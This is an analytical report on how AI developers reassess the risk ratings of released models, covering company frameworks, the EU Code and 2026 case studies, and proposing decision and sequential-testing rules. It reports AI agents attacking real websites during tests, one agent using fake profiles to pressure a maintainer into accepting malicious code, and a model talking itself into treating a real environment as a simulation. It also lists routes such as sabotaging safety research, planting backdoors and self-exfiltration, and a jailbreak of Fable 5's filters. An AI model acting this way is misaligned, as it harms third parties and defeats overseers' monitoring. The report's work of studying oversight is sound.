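Anthropic's policy used to include a trigger that could require existing models to be tested again. Version 2.2, from May 2025, provided for preliminary assessments "on both new and existing models, as needed". A model went on to comprehensive testing if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo it. It qualified if its scores on automated tests matched what Anthropic would expect from four times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated since that model's testing.

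Anthropic used those six months as a rough proxy for how much the methods had improved, because it had no better measure. In six months, a new scaffold might double a score, or nothing important might change.

In the comprehensive tests, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in methods that a moderately resourced group could use. If it couldn't, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. It also had to forecast how much scores would rise before the next round. It aimed to finish the comprehensive tests within about a month.

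The original 2023 policy set the interval at three months. Anthropic extended it to six months in October 2024, explaining that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models. The reports cover more models than the EU's six-month rule, which applies only to a company's most capable ones. Each report must include evaluation results for every model it covers, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to retest old models. The company expects to analyse similar models together.

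Between reports, Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has analysed. New evidence about an old model does not trigger an extra analysis under either rule.

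A report's coverage can stop as much as 30 days before publication, which adds to the possible wait. Suppose Anthropic publishes a report on 1 July that covers the period to 1 June, and on 2 June somebody discovers that an old model is far better at hacking than its tests suggested. The next report might not appear until 1 January, seven months after the discovery. Anthropic could act sooner, and its policy provides for bug bounties and threat intelligence to watch for jailbreaks. But it has not committed to publishing a new analysis of the old model before 1 January.

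In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund relay an argument for the rewritten policy. Under the old policy, a model that crossed a threshold could have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause in development, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed. Under the new policy, Anthropic has less reason to avoid admitting that a model is more dangerous than it thought, but the admission also obliges it to do less. Williams and Freund came to see the change fairly positively because it adds transparency, but they note that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress.

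Anthropic also has a separate framework for its legal obligations. By signing the EU Code, the company committed to Measure 7.6, including the grounds for reassessment that its own policy leaves out.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mostly covers changes that OpenAI makes itself. It applies to "any new or updated deployment" that might plausibly reach a capability threshold without suitable safeguards. An existing model can qualify after a "significant change in the deployment conditions", such as the release of its weights or a major new feature. Neither example covers a scaffold that someone outside OpenAI builds around the model.

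OpenAI promises to follow advances in elicitation and "reassess our evaluations as needed". That means reviewing the tests, but doesn't clearly include rerunning them on released models. The framework is firmer about safeguards. If OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected", it will check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. So a new jailbreak would more clearly trigger a review than a discovery that the model is better at biology than its rating assumed. The framework sets no fixed date for retesting a released model.

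In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the EU Code and SB 53. OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The newer document follows Measure 7.6 closely, but several phrases differ.

| | EU Code | OpenAI's version |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | Provide "an updated Model Report" | "determine whether to update" the report |
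| No update needed if | Capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed" | Capabilities "have not materially changed" |
| Integration into software | "integrations into AI systems" | "integrations into OpenAI's systems" |
| Incidents | Serious incidents and near misses, including those with "a similar model" | "a serious incident" |
| Quick tests | Signatories "will continuously" assess risk, partly through these tests | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |

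Each difference gives OpenAI more discretion not to reassess. For example, the phrase about OpenAI's systems leaves out products other companies have built around the model. The gap may be small in practice, since OpenAI presents its grounds as examples and committed to the Code's full text by signing it. But an employee who relied on the company's list would find nothing about outside tools, extra inference compute or better evaluation methods. OpenAI does keep the rule about conditions declared in advance, and it records when its justification for a model might stop holding.

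A company may also have to assess a model before it finishes a planned revision of its framework. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company announced that, based on tests from the previous few days, it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI was still preparing the new version of the framework at the time.

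### How twelve companies scored

Google DeepMind's framework has a weak event trigger. Stelling and colleagues quote a passage stating that the company's safeguards and its structured arguments that a model is safe "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The company decides both whether the evidence calls for a change and whether to make one. It does not commit to retesting its safeguards at regular intervals.

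Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria that draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Five of the criteria directly concern reassessing a released model.

| What the framework should commit the company to | Best score | Companies at 10% or below |
|---|---|---|
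| Test at set intervals | Anthropic, 100% | 7 of 12 |
| Allow for improvements after training, such as better scaffolding | Anthropic and Microsoft, 50% | 7 of 12 |
| Watch for changes in outside risks, such as cheaper elicitation | Google DeepMind, 50% | 10 of 12 |
| Look for new kinds of risk after release | Meta and Cohere, 50% | 9 of 12 |
| Bring newly found risks into later assessments | Meta, 75% | 10 of 12 |

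Companies did worst at monitoring risks outside the model and using what they found. Even Meta's score of 75% needs qualification. Meta commits to designing new tests when it identifies a new threat, but Stelling and colleagues point out that this process starts only if a model can enable someone to carry out an entire threat scenario. A model that helps with most of the steps could already be dangerous.

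Anthropic's 100% score applies to its 2025 policy, which has since changed. Microsoft's framework had a similar provision, calling for new tests at least every six months to check for progress in fine-tuning and tools. Naver, a South Korean company, set a three-month interval, or a shorter one if performance rose sixfold.

The scores measure written commitments, so they may miss good monitoring that a company hasn't described. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that scoring takes judgement and that low marks may be natural in such a young field. Still, outsiders can hold a company only to what it has written down. None of the 12 frameworks promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, though the EU Code limits how long a signatory can delay publication.

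### Calendar or events?

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) draws on a workshop where 22 experts considered whether dates or events are better triggers for reassessment. They were discussing risk models, which estimate how likely an AI system is to lead to a given harm, but a risk rating goes out of date for many of the same reasons.

Workshop participants generally agreed that updates should follow substantive changes in the evidence, not just a fixed calendar, but they reached no consensus on how often to update. Jackson and colleagues suggest several events that could justify an update: the release of a significantly more capable model, a newly documented attack campaign, a new capability result, or the failure of a core assumption. They argue that people who rely only on a calendar update too rarely when things change fast and waste effort when nothing has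 changed.

To help recognise which events matter, the participants also suggested that whoever builds a risk model keep a list of its assumptions, with the evidence for each and how confident they are in it. A developer could do the same for a rating. If the coding assistant's rating assumed that few attackers would spend more than $100 on an attempt, the developer would immediately see that a fall in token prices was a problem for that rating. Such a list works much like the EU's conditions declared in advance, except that the developer can keep adding to it.

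Event triggers are the better main rule, but they fail when nobody notices the event. OpenAI took weeks to notice the Medicare breach, even though its own agent was responsible. Gradual improvements in other people's scaffolds are easier to miss.

Scheduled retests can catch changes that a developer would otherwise miss. Suppose a developer hears about 70% of important changes within half a month and never hears about the rest, but runs a full retest every six months that catches anything it missed. If a change is equally likely to happen at any point between retests, the developer would catch the missed changes after three months on average.

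| Rule | Average time to discovery | Changes never found |
|---|---|---|
| Retest every six months | 3 months | None |
| Retest after events | 0.5 months for those it hears about | 30% |
| Both | About 1.25 months | None |

The average for both rules is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.25 months. Real retests would also miss some changes, but doing them on a schedule would still limit how long many of the others could go unnoticed.

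A fixed date has other advantages. A reassessment after an event requires somebody in the company to argue that an existing rating may be wrong, possibly against colleagues who would have to pay for new safeguards, whereas a scheduled review requires no such argument. A fixed date is also easier to enforce, because a regulator can see that a report is late but can't easily tell that a developer has overlooked a relevant blog post.

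Scheduled reviews are particularly useful for ratings that are too high. A break-in attracts attention, but nothing comparable happens when a model turns out to be less dangerous than its developer feared. A mistaken precaution can therefore stay in place for years, as varenicline's boxed warning did. A regular review would at least require the developer to consider whether the precaution was still justified.

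The main objection to reassessing models on a fixed schedule is the amount of work, and Anthropic's experience with three-month intervals suggests that this is a real problem. A developer could reduce the work by first rerunning a sample of the original tests with the best current scaffold and a larger token budget, then doing a full assessment only if the scores had risen enough to matter. It could then also check older models that many people still use, which the EU's six-month rule can leave out.

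## What happened when the ratings of released models were reopened?

Developers have published very few changes to the ratings of models they had already released. The two best examples are in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models and corrected its February estimate about chemical and biological weapons. In June, the US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline, but nobody changed a formal rating.

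### Misalignment in high-stakes settings

Anthropic had called sabotage risk very low three times before August 2026. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk from the models on sale in summer 2025 was very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic kept that rating in the "Sabotage" section of the February 2026 edition of its *Risk Report*. In April it rated the risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than for earlier models.

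In the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic renamed the category "Misalignment in high-stakes settings". *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the document, reproduces the definition. A model's computation is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the constitution Anthropic has written for its models. The computation must also be able to influence the model's output, but it doesn't have to be observable, and honest mistakes don't count.

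The stakes are high if the misalignment contributes to one of eight routes to catastrophe. For example, a model might deliberately do poor safety research, hide backdoors in code, poison its successors' training data, or copy itself out of the company. It might also interfere with research at other AI developers or with government decisions. The assessment focused on Claude Mythos 5 and on Model 2, a somewhat stronger model that Anthropic uses only internally.

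Anthropic divided the risk into misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each part, it considered three factors:

expected harm = probability × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

The formula adds the parts to get the total estimate. Anthropic argued mostly in words, but the formula shows how a rating can rise without any change in the model. If a developer believes its monitoring would prevent 95% of the harm and then learns it would prevent only 80%, the unprevented share rises from 5% to 20% and the estimate quadruples.

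The signal to reopen the ratings was a series of attacks on real targets during cybersecurity tests. In one of Anthropic's own evaluations, models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. AISI then ran a test in which it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and removed its normal safeguards. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account, reports that AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and that in ten runs the agents acted against real targets on their own initiative. Of the 19 such actions, Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These figures can't show which model was more likely to act this way without the number of runs for each.

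In the most serious case, according to the office of US Representative Casar, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake online profiles and used them to pressure the person overseeing the project.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic rates the risk very low |
| April | The earliest incident in Anthropic's own tests |
| 15 July | The period formally covered by the August report ends |
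| 21 July | OpenAI discloses a similar failure |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review its test transcripts |
| 25–28 July | AISI runs its challenge |
| 30 July | Anthropic's incidents become public |
| 4 August | AISI discloses its results |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the rating of low |

Anthropic made the decision itself, about four months after the first incident but only 22 days after it began the review. It took account of events that occurred after the report's coverage date, and it raised the rating before it had seen AISI's transcripts.

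It also thought that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. That reasoning makes sense because an agent that attacks a stranger's software during a hacking test doesn't fit neatly into any of the eight routes, and Anthropic's policy has no separate category for cyberattacks. The incidents therefore gave less information about the size of any risk on the list than about the chance that the list had left something out.

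The new label had few visible consequences. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing its AI development broadly, and Mowshowitz points out that the company seems to have no strict definition separating very low, low and medium risk. Unlike crossing a capability threshold, moving from "very low" to "low" doesn't clearly require new safeguards.

Mowshowitz thought the new rating was still too favourable and leaned towards "medium". He noted that Anthropic had separately rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, so the total risk could hardly have been very low. He also doubted the company's assurance that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour, because Anthropic had missed the internet access until OpenAI's troubles prompted a search.

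The Office of Rep. Casar made the same complaint in a follow-up letter to the company, arguing that nothing in the company's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The letter quotes Anthropic's account of one incident, in which Mythos 5 reasoned that its next step would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then persuaded itself that they were simulated. A model that mistakes a real environment for a simulation can cause harm without intending to, and better test awareness would not prevent that harm if the model still reached the wrong conclusion.

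Outside scrutiny of this rating was limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

This is only partly a re-rating of released models. Mythos 5 was released after the February report, Model 2 has never been released, and the category has a new name and perhaps a somewhat different scope. Some of the increase may reflect stronger models. The April assessment of Mythos Preview had already moved upward before anyone knew about the incidents.

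### The chemical and biological weapons rating

Anthropic's second change is a clearer case because it applied to models that were already in use. In February the company said there was a very low risk that its models would help people make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In August it said the February rating should have been low rather than very low.

The ratings were reopened after the discovery that Anthropic's filters had been off in 133 million chats with contractors. Around 50,000 people took part, vetted only by the outside firms that supplied them. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of anything they would have flagged, so Anthropic's reviewers received no warnings.

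Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept, using Claude Sonnet 5 to look for dangerous requests. Apart from authorised attack tests, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. It still raised the rating, because the old one had assumed a protection that was missing for part of the traffic, and a gap of that size made other undiscovered gaps more likely.

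The fault lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and the mistaken rating stood from February to August. Anthropic had kept many of the transcripts throughout, so it could have found the fault by checking whether the filters were running, but not by any new test of the models.

How much the gap mattered depends on how people would use a model to build a weapon. Anthropic argues that meaningful help would take repeated conversations over weeks, which makes a contractor's occasional exchanges a small risk. Mowshowitz replies that a group might be stuck on a single problem that one good answer could solve. Both accept that similar unknown gaps are the larger worry. The search of old transcripts can reassure people only about this gap.

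### METR's challenge to the research rating

Another category in the August report is the risk that AI will speed up AI research. Anthropic rated this risk low, with less confidence than before, and said that the relevant threshold in its policy had not been reached. The threshold is reached when automated research doubles the pace of AI progress, compared with the pace before AI began to contribute. Anthropic treats this as an early warning. The danger it fears most is an effective scale-up of at least a thousandfold within a year.

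METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, 83 days after the report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the report with a private version that METR had read. Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but below a factor of 2, while its private central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

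The measurement is too rough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader study published the same day, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times.

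METR thinks AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. But if the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 60% of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1.6 times as fast, which is below the threshold. However, AI may already have been helping somewhat in 2024 and 2025, so a comparison with those years could understate its total effect. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the study, thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

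The answer matters in practice even if the risk is low either way. Anthropic's policy lists measures the company plans to complete by the time its models reach the threshold, including much stronger security and comprehensive logs of its AI development. In August, the company reported only partial progress on them. Anthropic therefore gets more time if it says its models haven't reached the threshold, which is a good reason for somebody else to check that claim.

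Few outsiders could have done so, because METR relied on extensive private data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that its release could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe what was missing. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Readers can see that a well-informed evaluator disagreed with Anthropic, but they can't judge for themselves which was right.

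METR's reviews can affect what Anthropic publishes. METR reviewed the equivalent section of the February report and wrote in May that it expected Anthropic to update the public version to reflect changes discussed in a revised review (METR, 2026).

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's intervention in June concerned hacking, for which Anthropic had no formal risk rating. The company had instead managed the danger by restricting access. It offered Mythos 5 by invitation only and gave the public Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but broader filters.

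Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, allowing the model to find software flaws and potentially exploit them. Anthropic said the researchers' report had prompted the government's concern, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Officials were already uneasy because Anthropic had warned earlier in the year how good its Mythos model was at finding such flaws.

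On Friday 12 June, days after Anthropic unveiled the two models, the Commerce Department restricted access to them using export controls, which normally limit what companies may sell or send abroad. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) described the order as unprecedented. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic said it had no choice but to disable both models for everyone, and did so that evening.

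The government made little evidence public. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive*, Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that the company called the problem narrow and had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Most of what outsiders know about the signal therefore comes from the company the order restricted.

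| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic receives the order and disables both models | 0 |
| 26 June | The government allows Mythos 5 to return for selected organisations | 14 |
| 30 June | Anthropic announces that Fable 5 is widely available again | 18 |
| 1 July | News organisations report the end of the ban | 19 |

Fable 5 returned to general use, while Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations that the federal government had approved. This approval requirement is the only clear condition on the public record. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited "significant progress" in the negotiations, without saying what Anthropic had to fix or how the government decided it was safe to lift the ban.

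Customers lost both models with a few hours' notice and had to return to weaker ones such as Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed online. Anthropic apologised for the disruption and said it believed the order was a misunderstanding. Neither side appears to have published an estimate of the cost. It was probably modest for most customers, who had been using the new models for only a few days. The same order would have cost far more if companies had been using the model in their products for a year.

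The best argument for the government is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic had decided that the public should not have Mythos 5 without extra filters, so a method that defeated the filters could give the public much of what Anthropic had withheld. Officials who had just learned of such a method could reasonably want the model offline while they found out how serious it was.

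Anthropic replied that other sufficiently capable models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same flaw and write a working exploit. If that is correct, disabling Fable 5 prevented little harm, because attackers could have used a model still on sale. But the argument relies on one example, and a model that finds the same flaw as its predecessor may still find many others that the predecessor would miss. Testing both on a larger set of flaws would have been a better comparison.

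Export controls were also a poor match for the problem. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, but the order didn't bar Americans from using the models. The models went offline for everybody only because Anthropic couldn't separate American users from foreign ones. An order to disable Fable 5 until its filters worked would have addressed the stated concern more directly and let Anthropic's foreign staff help fix them.

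Anthropic itself confirmed that the bypass existed, so the available evidence doesn't support calling the episode a false alarm. The dispute is about how much danger the bypass added, and the government hasn't published an assessment that would let others judge.

### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, eight days after version 2.2 of its policy took effect, it applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. The company had been able to rule out that earlier models reached the capability threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It hadn't established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but after testing the model it could no longer clearly show that it didn't.

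Those safeguards included filters to block help with biological weapons and better security for the model's weights. The security was meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable state hackers. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day without the stronger safeguards.

Because the company acted at launch, no customer had to give up a model they were already using, and the stronger safeguards covered the public version from the first day. If the company was wrong about the danger, the main downsides were some unnecessary refusals and the expense of running the filters.

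The disadvantage, as with drug warnings, is that nobody may find out whether the precaution was needed. Anthropic called the decision provisional but doesn't appear to have published a later finding on whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Once a model has the stronger safeguards, its developer gains little from an expensive study that might justify removing them, especially when a more capable successor will need them anyway.

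The Opus 4 decision also depended on the filters being switched on. According to The Next Web, the failure in the contractors' chats began in May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards. Part of the precaution was therefore missing for these users from the start, and Anthropic took almost a year to correct this.

### Why are there so few re-ratings?

A case should count as a re-rating only if the model had a formal rating, was already in use, and had that rating changed because of later evidence.

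| Case | Is it a re-rating of released models? |
|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons, August 2026 | Yes, from very low to low |
| Misalignment, August 2026 | Partly, because newer models may explain some of the increase |
| Automated research, November 2026 | No, METR agreed with the rating and questioned the threshold |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | No, the government restricted access without a published rating |
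| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | No, Anthropic decided before release |

There are therefore two known reclassifications of released models, one clear and one partial, both upward and both at Anthropic. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the main developers of open-weight models don't appear to have published any. OpenAI reconsidered Astra's cybersecurity rating in August 2026, but it hadn't released the model yet. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in AISI's challenge and also attacked real targets, but there is no known change to its rating.

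The difference between the two companies may come more from what they rate than from how careful they are. If an agent attacks the wrong target or someone forgets to switch on a filter, Anthropic's ratings of overall risk can rise while OpenAI's capability ratings stay unchanged.

The risk from most released models may really be stable. That is believable for old or weak models, which remain far below any threshold however hard people push them, but much less so for recent ones, because AISI found that a larger token budget let the best models handle cyber tasks seven times as long. A broad rating can also stay the same when a model changes a lot. "Low" has no published upper limit, and a model can improve a great deal within OpenAI's High category before it becomes Critical.

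The rapid replacement of models explains more. Between February and June 2026, Anthropic introduced Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer that has to assess a new model every few weeks has little time to reassess the previous one. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report runs to more than 65 pages, of which about one covers all models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2. This brief treatment is reasonable if an older model is less capable and has the same safeguards, because its risk should then be lower. But it is inadequate for a fault like the missing filters, which was unrelated to a model's capability.

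There is good evidence that developers often don't look for problems. Anthropic's models hacked a real target in April, but the company didn't search for such cases until July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own. The missing filters went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic also found that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models. Anthropic publishes unusually detailed reports, and there is little reason to think that its less forthcoming competitors have had no such failures.

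Companies can also change the criteria instead of the rating. Anthropic revised two of its thresholds between the February and August reports. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will find a reason to modify the threshold. He also expects developers to treat an obviously dangerous model as though it had crossed a threshold that it technically hadn't. Either response might be sensible, but neither would appear in a count of re-ratings.

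Replacement and lack of searching probably explain most of the shortage, though the count can't prove it. A developer that retests an old model and finds no change has little reason to announce the result, so dozens of unannounced reassessments may have left ratings unchanged. EMA publishes how many potential drug signals it closed each year without further action. If AI developers published similar counts for their released models, outsiders could tell which companies had looked and found nothing and which had never looked.

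## How strong should a signal be before a model is reassessed or restricted?

The EU Code requires a new assessment when a developer has "reasonable grounds" to think the old one no longer holds, and OpenAI promises to review its safeguards on "reasonable evidence" that they are failing. Neither explains how much evidence is reasonable. The amount should depend on what the developer would do next, because rerunning a test is far less disruptive than cutting off customers.

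Decision theory offers a way to work out how strong a signal should be. The thresholds and deadlines below are a proposal that no known law or company policy uses, and the numbers in the examples are invented. Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier AI risk management in general notably lacks a stable scientific consensus.

### The decision rule

Call a model under-rated if it is more dangerous than its rating indicates. Let p be the probability that a model is under-rated, C the cost of acting, and L the loss that acting would avoid if the model is under-rated. The developer pays C either way but avoids L only if the model really is under-rated, so the expected benefit of acting is p × L. Acting is worthwhile when:

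p × L > C, or p > C / L

Suppose the developer of the coding assistant is considering limiting its hacking-related functions to verified customers, which would cost the company and its users $2 million. If the assistant's risk is under-rated, the restriction would avoid $10 million of expected harm, for example a 2% chance of an attack that does $500 million of damage. The threshold for restriction is therefore a 2 / 10, or 20%, probability that the risk is under-rated.

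A reassessment reduces harm only if it leads the developer to restrict the model. If the assistant is under-rated, restricting it avoids $10 million in harm at a cost of $2 million, so discovering the error is worth $8 million. If the reassessment costs $160,000, it is worthwhile when the probability that the assistant is under-rated exceeds 0.16 / 8, or 2%. This threshold assumes that the reassessment always gives the right answer. If it misses a quarter of under-rated models, its average value for an under-rated model falls to $6 million and the threshold rises to 2.7%.

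L covers only the harm that the action would prevent, which can be much less than the harm the model could do. Restricting an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded prevents very little harm, so C / L may be above 100% no matter how dangerous the model is. The same applies if attackers can easily switch to an equally capable competing model.

When several responses are available, the developer should compare each with the next mildest one. Suppose withdrawing the assistant completely would cost $5 million and avoid $14 million of harm. Compared with doing nothing, the threshold for withdrawal is 36%. Compared with the restriction, withdrawal costs an extra $3 million and avoids an extra $4 million of harm, so the threshold rises to 75%.

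### Combining two signals

Suppose the starting estimate, or prior, is that 1% of models like the assistant are under-rated at release. A researcher then reports that a new scaffold greatly improves a similar model's hacking. The developer judges that such a report is six times more likely if its own assistant is under-rated than if it isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of six.

To see how the report changes the probability, suppose there are 10,000 such models, and the signal appears for 60% of the under-rated ones and 10% of the others.

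| | Under-rated models | Correctly rated models | Share under-rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| After one signal | 60 | 990 | 5.7% |
| After two independent signals | 36 | 99 | 26.7% |

One signal raises the probability above the 2% threshold, so the developer should reassess the assistant. A second independent signal of the same strength, such as a misuse report from an unrelated victim, raises it above 20%, so the developer should also restrict the assistant.

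At 26.7%, the restriction will prove unnecessary almost three times out of four. It is still the right choice, because the harm it would avoid is five times the loss it causes. But the developer should treat it as temporary and complete the reassessment quickly.

The second signal might instead be a news story about the first researcher's post. Journalists would have written the story whether or not the assistant was under-rated, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 5.7%. Many second signals are only partly independent of the first. For example, a second researcher who tests the same scaffold on the same tasks provides some new evidence, but a fault in the tasks would mislead both researchers. If the second result is only twice as likely when the assistant is under-rated, the probability rises to 10.8%, which is too low for a restriction. A developer can check for overlap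 by asking whether the second signal would probably have appeared even if the first was a mistake.

The developer then uses the result of the reassessment to update the probability that the model is under-rated. Suppose a reassessment detects 80% of under-rated models and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the developer carries it out after one signal and finds nothing, the probability falls from 5.7% to 1.3%, and the developer can close the matter. After two signals, a clean result reduces the probability from 26.7% to 7.1%. The developer should then lift the restriction but test again with a different method, because 7.1% is still above the threshold for reassessment.

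### Which inputs matter most

| Change to the example | After one signal | After two independent signals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7%, reassess | 26.7%, restrict |
| Prior of 0.5% | 2.9%, reassess | 15.3%, reassess |
| Prior of 5% | 24.0%, restrict | 65.5%, restrict |
| Each signal 3 times likelier | 2.9%, reassess | 8.3%, reassess |
| Each signal 20 times likelier | 16.8%, reassess | 80.2%, restrict |

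The case for reassessing after one signal holds in every row, and would still hold if the reassessment cost $450,000 instead of $160,000. The case for restricting after two signals is much less secure, because it fails if the prior or the strength of each signal is half as large, or if the restriction costs $3 million instead of $2 million. Developers should therefore spend most of their effort on estimating the numbers behind a restriction, and above all on checking whether the signals are independent.

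A model with a 5% prior probability of being under-rated is above the 2% threshold before any signal arrives. This is a reason to retest models that scored close to a capability threshold, even without a signal. If the prior is 1%, a single signal would have to be about 25 times more likely to appear when a model is under-rated than when it is correctly rated to justify a restriction without further evidence.

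If the restriction would avoid $1 billion of expected harm, its threshold is 0.2%, which is below the 1% prior. By these figures, the developer should have restricted the model from the day it was released, so either the release was a mistake or the figures are wrong. An estimate of $1 billion should reflect how likely a catastrophe is if the model is under-rated, as well as how bad it would be.

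### Why frequent checks produce false alarms

Suppose a developer checks its incident counts every week and treats a result as a signal if chance alone would produce it 5% of the time. If nothing is wrong and the weekly tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.95^52 = 93%

The developer should expect two or three false alarms a year from a correctly rated model. If 93% of correctly rated models set off at least one alarm during the year, then having set one off is almost no evidence that a model is under-rated.

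Researchers who monitor vaccines face the same problem. *Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events* describes how the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project sponsored by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, combined data from eight health plans every week to monitor a new meningococcal vaccine. It used the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, which Martin Kulldorff and colleagues set out in full in 2011. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the version for counts of events. If c is the number of events so far and μ is the number expected if the product is safe, the score is:

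LLR = μ − c + c × ln(c / μ)

The score measures how much better the data fit a raised risk than the normal one, and it is zero unless c is greater than μ. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains that an older test by the statistician Abraham Wald requires the user to choose one increase to look for, such as a doubling. MaxSPRT instead uses whichever increase fits the data best.

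Researchers raise an alarm when the score reaches a critical value set in advance. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to find this value. A computer simulates a million histories in which nothing is wrong and records the highest score in each. The critical value is the score that only 5% of these histories exceed. The chance of a false alarm is then 5% for the whole period, however many times the researchers check the data.

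Suppose the coding assistant's developer expects one confirmed case a month in which the assistant exceeds its permissions. The developer plans to monitor until the expected total reaches ten cases and won't raise an alarm on fewer than three confirmed cases. Kulldorff and Silva's critical value for this plan is 3.06.

| Month | Expected so far | Observed so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.39 |
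| 2 | 2 | 5 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 1.93 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 3.16 |

The alarm comes in month four. An ordinary test at the 5% level would have raised it in month three, when there were seven cases against an expected three. Seven or more would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The alarm comes a month later here because the method allows for repeated checks, which would otherwise make a false alarm more likely.

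Without a minimum number of events, a single early case can trigger a signal. Kulldorff and Silva recommend setting the minimum between three and six. This allows a lower critical value, so the test often detects a moderate increase in risk sooner.

### When there are too few incidents

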